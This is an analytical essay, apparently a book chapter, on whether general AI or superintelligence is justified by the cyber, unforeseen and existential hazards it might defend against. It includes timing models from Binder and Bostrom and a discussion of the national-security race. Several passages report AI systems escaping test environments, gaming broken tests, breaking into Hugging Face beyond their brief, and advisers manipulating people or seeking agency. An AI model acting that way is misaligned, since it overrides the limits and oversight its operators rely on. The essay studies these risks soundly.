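A program can also be insecure because the mathematics behind its cryptography is weak. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. These signatures let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The AI model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For a 128-bit key, that would reduce an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of 18 billion billion.

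The attack exposed HAWK as a weak design before anyone was using it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), considers the timing excellent because engineers are already replacing older cryptography with "post-quantum" methods and can still choose between candidates. He makes an exception for the possibility that AI breaks all the mathematical problems the new methods rely on. Green adds on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that an attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run it against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys.

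On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were no immediate threat to the public. They brought forward their own switch to those standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

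The severity of the weaknesses remains unclear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a statement from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if an attack is possible but few people know how to carry it out. Switching algorithms will protect new messages, but not those that somebody has already recorded and can decrypt later.

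### The same models attack

Defenders and attackers use the same skill to find software flaws. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. In April the institute had reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

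Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took a little over five hours and used about $50 of computing. The institute had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A company with alert staff would be harder to attack, but the test leaves little doubt about the model's technical ability.

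Attackers are already using such models. SC Media reports that suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, though no one had intended them to. The following month, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

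General AI is therefore defending partly against a danger that general AI created. Criminals and spies exploited software flaws long before language models existed, so removing those flaws is a real benefit. But it would be circular to count the new, cheap attacks as a reason for having built the models that make them possible. Whether to use the models now is a different question, because attackers already have them and a hospital would face these attacks even if it refused to use a model itself.

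The case is also stronger for general-purpose models than for superintelligence, because existing models find more flaws than people can fix. Searching for flaws requires some autonomy, since an agent may need to run thousands of experiments. It can run them on an isolated copy of a program, but the Hugging Face break-in suggests that developers can't assume the isolation will hold.

### Giving defenders a head start

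Developers have responded with staggered access, giving a dangerous capability to trusted defenders before releasing it more widely. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to organisations that build or maintain important software, about 50 by May. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that the company was most worried by the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack. Similarly, OpenAI announced a broad release of Astra in September but initially limited its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

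A head start only helps if defenders use it to fix things. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source flaws that its models find:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
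| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so false alarms are a small part of the problem. But they had reviewed only one finding in six. Open-source maintainers, often volunteers, then have to write the fixes, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. Only 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch. That figure may be too pessimistic, because some reports were recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

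Companies that control their own code have moved faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

A patch protects only the people who install it. It can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Mythos Preview can write exploits for flaws that developers have already disclosed. Fixing most of the flaws may not be enough. If defenders have patched 90% of the flaws in a program and an attacker finds ten of the original flaws at random, the chance that at least one still works is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Proofs are attractive partly because they can remove a whole class of flaws at once.

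These figures show that defenders find flaws much faster than they repair them. The figures don't include the number of flaws that attackers exploited before anyone fixed them, which is the best measure of whether attackers or defenders are winning.

The best argument for more autonomy in software defence is that an AI could shorten the delay by writing, testing and installing patches without waiting for approval. The systems in DARPA's contest took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, though the organisers still checked the patches by hand. A faulty patch can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. A safer compromise is to let AI write and test patches and install them on a few machines first, then have people approve the wider release.

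### How much of this is existential?

The companies' August letter named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Attacks on them could kill many people, but survivors could repair the equipment and restore service. A widespread failure of cryptography would disrupt banking and expose secrets, but people could recover from it too, because replacement standards already exist. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the December statement as a strong sign that no such failure is imminent. Ord's table does not list cyberattacks separately.

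Cyberattacks could still contribute to an existential catastrophe by making other hazards worse. For example, an attack that causes a false alarm in a missile-warning system might lead a government to launch its own missiles. The best protections against this are keeping the system off the internet and requiring people to confirm warnings with independent sensors, neither of which needs advanced AI.

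Software security is more closely connected with the risk from AI itself. A thief who copied a powerful model could run it without the developer's safeguards, and an AI trying to escape human control would probably need to break into other computers. Better software security would therefore reduce the risk Ord considers the largest. Proofs could be especially valuable because even a superintelligent attacker could not make verified code do what a correct proof rules out. It would have to look for a gap in the specification, a fault in the hardware or a person willing to give it a password.

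## Hazards that nobody has foreseen

The defences discussed so far all target dangers that somebody has already described. Astronomers know what an asteroid looks like in an image, and DNA companies have lists of dangerous genes. But the next existential hazard may be one that nobody has thought of. No military planner in 1925 could have prepared for nuclear weapons, because scientists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938. In 2002, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* ranked "something unforeseen" above asteroids in a list of ways humanity might suddenly die out. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30.

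These hazards support an argument for general AI that does not depend on any particular danger:

1. Nobody can specify some future hazards today.
2. A narrow AI system does only the task that somebody specified for it.
3. Only general intelligence can therefore deal with such hazards.
4. Human intelligence may be too slow or too limited to deal with them in time.
5. Humanity therefore needs artificial general intelligence, and perhaps superintelligence.

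### Where the argument comes from

The physicist David Deutsch provides much of the groundwork in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. According to Physics Today's review, he argues that people can solve any problem if they acquire the right knowledge, but that new problems will always arise. He told John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that only the laws of physics put an absolute limit on what people can learn.

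In *The Principle of Optimism*, Deutsch illustrates this with a condemned prisoner who gains a year's delay by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. During that year the prisoner might escape, or think of another task that pleases the king more. He cannot know in advance which idea will save him, so he should not plan as if no such idea will come. Deutsch concludes that societies need more than plans for foreseeable disasters, and should prepare for unforeseeable ones by becoming richer and learning faster.

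In a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) attributes humanity's power over other species to general intelligence. Early humans had no impressive claws, teeth or armour, but they defeated lions by inventing new ways to fight. Nothing about them suggested that their descendants would drive tanks. On this view, a mind far more intelligent than ours could invent answers to dangers that would defeat us.

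Discussing existential risk in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expects a superintelligence to make fewer mistakes than people, to notice more often when a new technology needs precautions, and to take those precautions more competently. These skills would be valuable against a hazard that nobody has foreseen, provided that the superintelligence was itself safe.

### How many responses a defender needs

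W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), gives the argument some mathematical support. It limits how well any regulator, such as a thermostat or an emergency service, can keep something steady. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the regulator makes the same response, then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

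Suppose random shocks heat a tank by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, and a cooler can remove either 0 or 3 degrees. The best policy is to run the cooler after any shock of 3 degrees or more, which leaves the tank 0, 1 or 2 degrees too warm. No policy can reduce the number of possible outcomes below three, because there are six shocks and only two responses. A cooler with six settings, one for each shock, could return the tank to its target every time. Similarly, a society with only a few possible responses cannot deal precisely with many different hazards.

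However, the law applies to the whole regulator, so people and all their tools count together. Six narrow tools with ten settings each can be set in a million combinations. The law does not provide a way to find the right combination, which is usually the hard part with a new hazard.

The law's condition also fails when one response works against many disturbances. Ashby's example is a tortoise's shell, which protects against blows and bites without the tortoise telling them apart. Insulating the tank would have a similar effect.

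### Situations that developers did not expect

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to a system from situations that are also new to its developers. A spam filter may never have processed a particular message, but its developers built it to handle messages of that kind. An unforeseen hazard would be new to both a defensive system and its developers.

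Chollet ranks systems by how far they can generalise:

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its developers worked out beforehand | A noughts-and-crosses program with a stored reply to every position |
| Local | New examples of a familiar kind | A classifier that recognises a new photograph of a cat |
| Broad | A wide category of tasks, including some situations its developers did not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
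| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | A human being |

Most narrow AI is at the local level of Chollet's ranking, and the weather emulators that failed on storms stronger than any in their training data show how such systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions. The ranking therefore supports step 2 of the argument. But it rates each system by itself, whereas a meteorologist who notices that an emulator has failed can switch to a physics-based model.

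### People already supply general intelligence

People using narrow tools have dealt with unforeseen hazards before. For decades, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because the gases seemed harmless. In 1974 two chemists calculated that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. A NASA satellite had also recorded the loss, but software had flagged the very low readings as probable errors. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases.

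The software failed because its developers had not expected such low readings, as we would expect from step 2. But people corrected the failure using a ground instrument, chemistry and a treaty, so step 3 gives no reason to build *artificial* general intelligence. The case for that depends on step 4. The response to CFCs took 13 years from the first warning to the treaty, and another hazard might leave less time.

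Deutsch's work does not support the claim that human intelligence is too limited. According to *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, he regards people as "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. In his view, a superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but it could not understand anything that people never could. Berry (2011), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity*, traces Deutsch's optimism to his confidence in human inventiveness. Time is still a problem, because the prisoner had a year to think and an hour might not have been enough.

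### Services that build other services

Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services offers a way to get general AI without a single general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and argues that a collection of programs can have it even if no single program does. Each program provides a "service", which Rohin Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* defines as producing a bounded result for some task with bounded resources and time. Examples include translating a document and building a new service.

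A system of AI services could build a narrow defensive tool after a hazard appears, so nobody would need to foresee the hazard. Suppose an unknown fungus starts killing the world's wheat, and officials want to find infected fields. One service interprets their request and asks them to clarify it. Another suggests designs, such as a classifier for satellite images. Others build the classifier, test it, monitor its performance and improve it. The finished classifier is narrow and only identifies infected fields, so officials still decide which ones to burn.

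*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay by Drexler, compares this arrangement with a space programme. Planners propose designs, managers choose between them and specialists do limited jobs. The spacecraft reaches the Moon even though no one person understands all of it. In Drexler's version, competing AI systems would propose and criticise plans, and people would choose between them.

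Drexler is defending more than narrow AI. His services could be superintelligent at their tasks, and he says that "comprehensive" means much the same as "general" in AGI. If he is right, protection from unforeseen hazards may require general AI but does not require a single autonomous agent.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander questions whether separate services could handle the hardest cases. In *Book Review* (2019), he points out that people planning a defence against nuclear attack have few past examples to learn from, so they rely on common sense drawn from many other subjects. Drexler accepts that such work may need AI that knows a lot about the world and can learn as it goes, but he would still call it a service. This fits his definition, although such a service would have much of the generality that his critics say is necessary.

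Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked how anyone would build a service to predict how disruptive a new technology will be. History provides little training data, and a narrow system could easily miss consequences without precedent. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but it could also replace many of the separate services. Shah replied that he could not really say how to build such a service. This is a serious gap, because a defence against unforeseen hazards has to spot unprecedented consequences.

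Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks are hard to split into separate parts. For example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing his critique, and revise it as he wrote. Diagnosing a new hazard may be similar, since a strange hospital report might make sense only to someone who also knows what a nearby factory produces.

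Something also has to decide which services to use and in what order. Ngo worries that a program good enough to do this for any task would need broad knowledge, long-term plans and control over the other services, which would make it much like the agent Drexler wants to avoid. People could coordinate the services instead, but Ngo expects companies to remove them from that role once a chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's advice.

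Shah also expects a unified system to perform better eventually, because training one system on a whole task has often worked better than dividing the task into parts by hand. Large language models have strengthened this objection, since one model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. But such models also work well in the kind of arrangement Drexler describes, as Claude did when it used specialised programs to design proteins.

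### Protection that needs no foresight

Some defences work even against hazards that nobody has foreseen. Stored grain, for example, can feed people whatever has destroyed the harvest. World grain stocks usually cover about 30% of a year's consumption. If a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or an unknown crop disease halved the harvest, these stocks could fill the gap for about seven months (0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 years). That assumes governments would share their stocks, which many would not.

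Filtering indoor air protects against many airborne diseases, because a filter traps small particles regardless of which virus they carry. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters in schools, offices and trains prevent 70% of those infections. Each case then causes 0.9 new ones, so the outbreak shrinks before anyone has a vaccine or even a test. If the virus were as contagious as measles, with about 15 new infections per case, the same filters would slow the outbreak but not stop it, because each case would still cause about 4.5 new ones.

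Refuges, such as isolated islands with stores of food and medicine, could keep some people alive if everything else failed. If each of ten refuges had an 80% chance of failing, and they failed independently, the chance of losing all ten would be 11% (0.8¹⁰). In practice the chance could be higher, because the refuges might share a supplier or one hazard might reach them all. Spare hospital beds, electrical transformers and vaccine factories would also be useful in many emergencies, although they would save fewer people in the worst cases.

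Narrow AI could help design filters or decide where to store grain, but most of these measures mainly need money. They are weakest against an intelligent enemy that searches for gaps, and against damage that lasts longer than the supplies. They can still give people time to understand a new hazard, so they partly address step 4.

### Too fast for people

How much time people have to respond to a hazard depends on how fast it spreads. If an epidemic began with one person and doubled every week, it would take 33 weeks to infect 8 billion people. A self-replicating machine that doubled every hour would pass 8 billion copies in 33 hours. People could organise a response during the epidemic, but after 33 hours they might still not agree on what the machine was.

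Speed alone does not call for general AI. The most promising kind of defence depends on whether the hazard is familiar as well:

| | Familiar hazard | Unfamiliar hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **People have time to decide** | People with narrow tools | People with a general-purpose adviser |
| **People have no time to decide** | A narrow automatic defence | Protection prepared in advance, or a general agent that can act alone |

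In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Gwern Branwen uses the case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* to show that people may be unable to step in before losses mount. But a simple program that stopped trading after a large loss could have contained the damage. An automatic defence can sometimes detect harm without identifying its cause.

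Branwen's larger argument is that people become the bottleneck as software gets faster. If human checks take up half of a trading system's reaction time, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. Human delay matters much less in slow emergencies. If officials spend five days on decisions during a 100-day response, an AI that decided instantly would save only 5% of the time.

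Drexler expects surprises that require large, superhumanly fast changes of strategy to be rare. Leaders could choose quickly from options that an AI had prepared, or approve responses beforehand. American nuclear strategy works this way, with years of planning behind a response that could begin almost immediately. But a detailed plan covers only what its authors imagined, so Drexler would have leaders approve strategies that allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. If the AI can use that flexibility without consulting anyone, the leaders will have given it much of the autonomy that his model was meant to avoid. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists when people might still want agents among the questions he has left underexplored.

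The most plausible hazards that are both new and extremely fast come from advanced AI and automated weapons. Like AI-enabled cyberattacks, they are a reason to prepare defences but not to build the first such system. At the extreme, some physicists have considered whether an accident could start a collapse of empty space that spread at nearly the speed of light. No agent, however intelligent, could see that coming in time to respond, so the only protection would be to work out the danger beforehand.

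### Beyond human understanding

A hazard might also be too complicated for people to understand. Yudkowsky places all human intelligence within a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human, which suggests that much greater minds are possible. Chollet considers human intelligence general only over the kinds of task that humans can encounter, while Deutsch thinks people can understand anything. Nobody can settle this disagreement with an example, because people already partly understand any hazard they can describe.

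People can use a defence without knowing how it works. Edward Jenner tested smallpox vaccination in 1796, about a century before scientists discovered viruses. A superintelligent adviser might likewise recommend a treatment that people could test on a small scale without fully understanding it. This is a good argument for developing a very capable, general adviser, but it does not show that the adviser needs power to act.

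It is hard to know whether to trust an AI adviser. If it is rewarded for good results, it has an incentive to exaggerate, because its plan can succeed only if people follow it. Drexler suggests scoring each plan on the expected result *if people adopt it*. The adviser then gains nothing by manipulating people, because its score does not depend on how likely they are to adopt the plan. He concedes that competition may still favour advisers whose answers are appealing rather than true.

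An honest AI adviser could also recommend giving itself more power. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan such an adviser can find may be to use the AI as an agent, because the AI may be the most effective resource its owners have. Officials could refuse, but in an emergency they did not understand, they might feel they had no choice.

### A new source of surprises

A general agent would be useful against unforeseen hazards because it could act in situations its developers had not thought of, but it would be hard to test for those situations in advance. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reports that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. One such incident is weak evidence that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but it shows that developers can fail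 to predict how a model will solve a problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem to grow because training a system to succeed also teaches it to pursue whatever helps it succeed. Lawfare's discussion of their book gives the example of a chess engine that protects its queen because doing so helps it win. A more general agent could learn to pursue many other things, including some its developers never considered.

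Researchers can foresee some of these dangers by looking for them systematically. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* identifies several new risks by sorting possible catastrophes into categories. But it finds that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of AI power, so a safe record at one level is limited evidence of safety at the next.

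Building a general agent would be justified only if it removed more risk than it added. Ord estimates a 1-in-5 chance of losing control to a more intelligent AI, which is six times his estimate for all unforeseen human-made hazards. By his figures, removing those hazards alone could not justify building one. An agent that also removed the risks from pandemics and war would offset more of the risk it added.

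## Whether other dangers justify building superintelligence sooner

Even if people can one day build a superintelligence that protects them from pandemics, war and every other hazard, they will still have to decide when to switch it on. Waiting gives safety researchers more time to make it reliable, but leaves people exposed to the other hazards in the meantime.

State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while governments keep nuclear weapons. Transition risk is a one-off danger from leaving that condition, such as the chance that a newly deployed superintelligence escapes human control. Waiting to build superintelligence adds to state risk but reduces transition risk if safety research makes progress.

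McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, used Ord's estimates to compare the safety gained by delaying superintelligence with the risk from other hazards in the meantime. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would reduce this by about one percentage point. Natural hazards, nuclear war and environmental damage together add only about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, some 300 times less, so on these figures they don't justify building superintelligence sooner.

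McAleese thinks other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens and self-replicating machines, are a better reason to build superintelligence sooner. By Ord's figures, their combined risk this century is about 8%, close to the 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first, it could guide humanity through these other transitions, which humanity would otherwise have to survive unaided before facing superintelligence as well. But building it sooner leaves less time for safety research, which could cancel the benefit.

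### The best date to deploy

A model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom describes as minimalist, makes this trade-off precise. Humanity faces a background chance h of extinction each year. At any time t it can deploy a superintelligence, which has a probability q(t) of being aligned. If the system is aligned, humanity is safe for good, and if not, everyone dies. The chance of surviving until t is e^(−ht), so the chance of a good outcome is

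P(t) = e^(−ht) × q(t)

The rate at which P changes is e^(−ht) × (q′ − hq), where q′ is the rate at which q is rising. Waiting therefore helps as long as q′/q is greater than h, and the best moment to deploy comes when

q′/q = h

Now suppose that the deployment risk, r = 1 − q, falls exponentially at a rate k. Then q′ = kr, and the condition becomes kr = h(1 − r), which gives

r = h / (h + k)

This is the largest deployment risk worth accepting. In Binder's example, h is 0.1% a year and k is 10% a year, so the limit is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. His value for h is close to Ord's estimates, which add up to about 9% per century for all risks except AI. If the deployment risk started at 20%, it would take 30 years to fall to 1%.

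Binder's formula can also be applied to narrow defences, though he did not do so. If these defences halved h to 0.05%, the acceptable risk would fall to about 0.5%, and the deployment risk would take about seven more years to fall to that level. Better narrow protection therefore weakens the case for building superintelligence sooner.

Halving h would be difficult, since even eliminating engineered pandemics would remove only a little over a third of Ord's total for hazards other than AI. Most of the benefit would come from the defences rather than from deploying later. With a starting risk of 20%, halving h raises the chance of a good outcome from 96.1% to 97.5% if the date stays the same, and waiting the extra seven years raises it only to 97.7%. Deploying a few years before or after the best date would make little difference, but deploying decades too early could be disastrous. Deploying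 immediately would give an 80% chance of a good outcome.

### Changing the assumptions

The acceptable risk depends heavily on both rates:

| Background risk per year (h) | Yearly fall in deployment risk (k) | Deployment risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (McAleese's state risks) | 10% | 0.03% |
| 0.05% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% (Binder's example) | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
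| 0.1% | 0% | Any |

In Binder's example, h does not depend on progress in AI. But Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons, control swarms of drones or raise tensions enough to start a major war. If such systems increased h to 1%, the acceptable risk would rise to 9%. As with AI-enabled cyberattacks, this danger would not justify having rushed, but it does mean that the safety of a pause depends on what people do during it. If they keep improving DNA screening and restrict the most dangerous models, h could fall during the pause.

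Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a broader case for speed. Suppose society takes 100 years to pass through a stage of technology with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. The total risk is about 10%, and moving twice as fast cuts it to about 5%. Stopping at that stage would eventually make extinction certain. However, this reasoning applies to state risk, which builds up with the time spent at a stage. If developing a technology creates the danger, they find that going faster can raise or lower the total risk. Their 2024 draft also concerned "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which technology in general speeds up, rather than a policy of rushing superintelligence ahead of the defences.

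Binder also assumes that an aligned superintelligence ends all risk. Suppose instead that it lowers the background risk from h to h₁, and that people value the future by how long they can expect humanity to last. The acceptable deployment risk is then

r = (h − h₁) / (h + k)

If superintelligence removed only half the background risk, the acceptable risk in Binder's example would also halve, to 0.5%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses when it would be a mistake to leave other problems for an aligned superintelligence to solve. One worry is that a system that obeys its owner perfectly could help that person become a permanent dictator, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

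The last assumption is that waiting makes superintelligence safer. If safety research made no progress, waiting would only add danger, and the best choice in the model would be to deploy at once, whatever the risk. Binder points out that even with progress, a constant background risk guarantees extinction in the end, so deploying eventually looks worthwhile at almost any level of risk. This conclusion depends on h never falling towards zero. If h started at 0.1% a year and narrow defences halved it every 50 years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 7%. Humanity would then have a 93% chance of surviving indefinitely without superintelligence, and deploying one with a 20% risk would be much more dangerous than never deploying one.

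### A government's own survival

Binder's h is the risk to all humanity, but a government may care more about its own survival. A government that thought it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would accept a deployment risk of 9%, although humanity as a whole should accept only 1%. Competition between states could make this worse, because in the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the shared catastrophe does not deter rivals from racing.

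Binder draws the uncomfortable conclusion that safety research can increase the danger by leading a government to deploy. Suppose a published technique cuts the deployment risk from 12% to 5%, so the threatened government deploys when it would otherwise have held back. But by the same formula, ordinary progress would have cut the risk to 9% within about three years, and the government would have deployed then, at a higher risk. The technique increases the danger only if something else, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government in the meantime.

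### People alive today and the 97% figure

Bostrom reaches a much more striking number by asking a different question. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

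(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means when x is below about 97%. More generally, the condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal.

The fatal condition is mostly ageing. If life expectancy rose from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would drop from 97% to 33%. If superintelligence removed a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction but did nothing about ageing or disease, the yearly death rate would fall from 2.5% to 2.4%, and the threshold would be 4%.

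Bostrom's timing model, which allows for safety progress, has the same structure as Binder's. The yearly death rate replaces h, and because it is 25 times larger than Binder's figure, the acceptable risk is much higher. If the deployment risk falls by 10% a year, the formula with h₁ gives an acceptable risk of about 19%. Someone should therefore wait only eight months if the initial risk is 20%, but about nine years if it is 50%.

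Defences against asteroids and pandemics barely affect this result. Eliminating a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction would lower the acceptable deployment risk from 18.6% to 18.0% and postpone the launch by about four months. Preventing disasters that humanity could survive would also have little effect. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity adds only 0.1 percentage points to a death rate of 2.5%.

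Better medicine could change the answer far more. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people could still expect to be alive. He accepts that specialised AI might produce such a breakthrough. Narrow tools that slow ageing are therefore more likely to weaken his case for haste than those that prevent extinction.

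The optimal launch dates also depend on how people value their future. With an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, discounting later years of life by 3% a year lengthens the optimal wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life before it, the optimal choice in the model is to launch immediately.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have an AGI-level system to study. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows. He therefore advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This advice depends on the assumed burst of progress, which is plausible but unmeasured.

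### Criticisms and replies

The most important limitation, which Bostrom states himself, is that he did not analyse which date would minimise existential risk. He had planned to, but left it for later work that "might never get done". His calculation gives no weight to anyone born later, so his 97% cannot show that superintelligence is worth a 97% risk of human extinction.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that even people alive today want more than a long and pleasant life. Many care about future generations, and he expects most people would refuse a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a gamble, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. He also accuses Bostrom of making reckless recommendations that Bostrom can later disown as mere calculations.

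Jan Kulveit made similar points in an online discussion of the paper. Bostrom replied that he would not necessarily endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might form part of a more complete view. He agreed that people would plausibly quote the paper misleadingly. He also said that in the surgery analogy the patient still makes the final decision, and an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but unlike a patient who chooses surgery, a company that launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who refused.

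Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already care much more about their current citizens than about people who might live in future millennia. Habryka accepted that people care less about the future, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

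Another reader of the paper tested how much that difference matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, even this modest concern for future people removes most of the urgency, because the best wait before launch rises from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years.

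Another objection to the 97% threshold is that the simple model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, only to show that building superintelligence would raise life expectancy if the risk were below that level. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to advance.

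Other readers questioned the choice between superintelligence and the status quo. One called it a false dichotomy, because AI without much autonomy or generality could still bring very large benefits and help people make wiser decisions about what to build next. Another objected that Bostrom calculates how a breakthrough against ageing would change the best date for superintelligence but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that progress had been slow and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, but he gave no estimate. He also wrote that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development".

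## The national-security case for racing to general AI

A government that would prefer to wait for safer AI may still race to build general AI if it expects a rival to build it first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued for a similar effort that June in his essay *Situational Awareness*. The White House called for unchallenged American dominance in technology in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, subtitled *Winning the Race*, but did not propose a government project to build superintelligence.

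The case for racing combines three claims:

1. The first country to have AGI or superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.
2. Only AGI can defend a country against a hostile AGI.
3. The leading country can use its lead to make the world safe.

Aschenbrenner makes the military claim most directly, comparing the advantage to that of nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to the defensive claim in November 2026, when he called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and then share the benefits with countries that join it.

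Wanting a general lead in technology is a more modest position. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe it as the dominant view in American politics and point out that it doesn't require a race to superintelligence. A country can lead in chips, drones and factories without building a general autonomous agent. They also think several superhuman narrow systems could plausibly bring economic benefits similar to AGI's.

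### Would the winner dominate?

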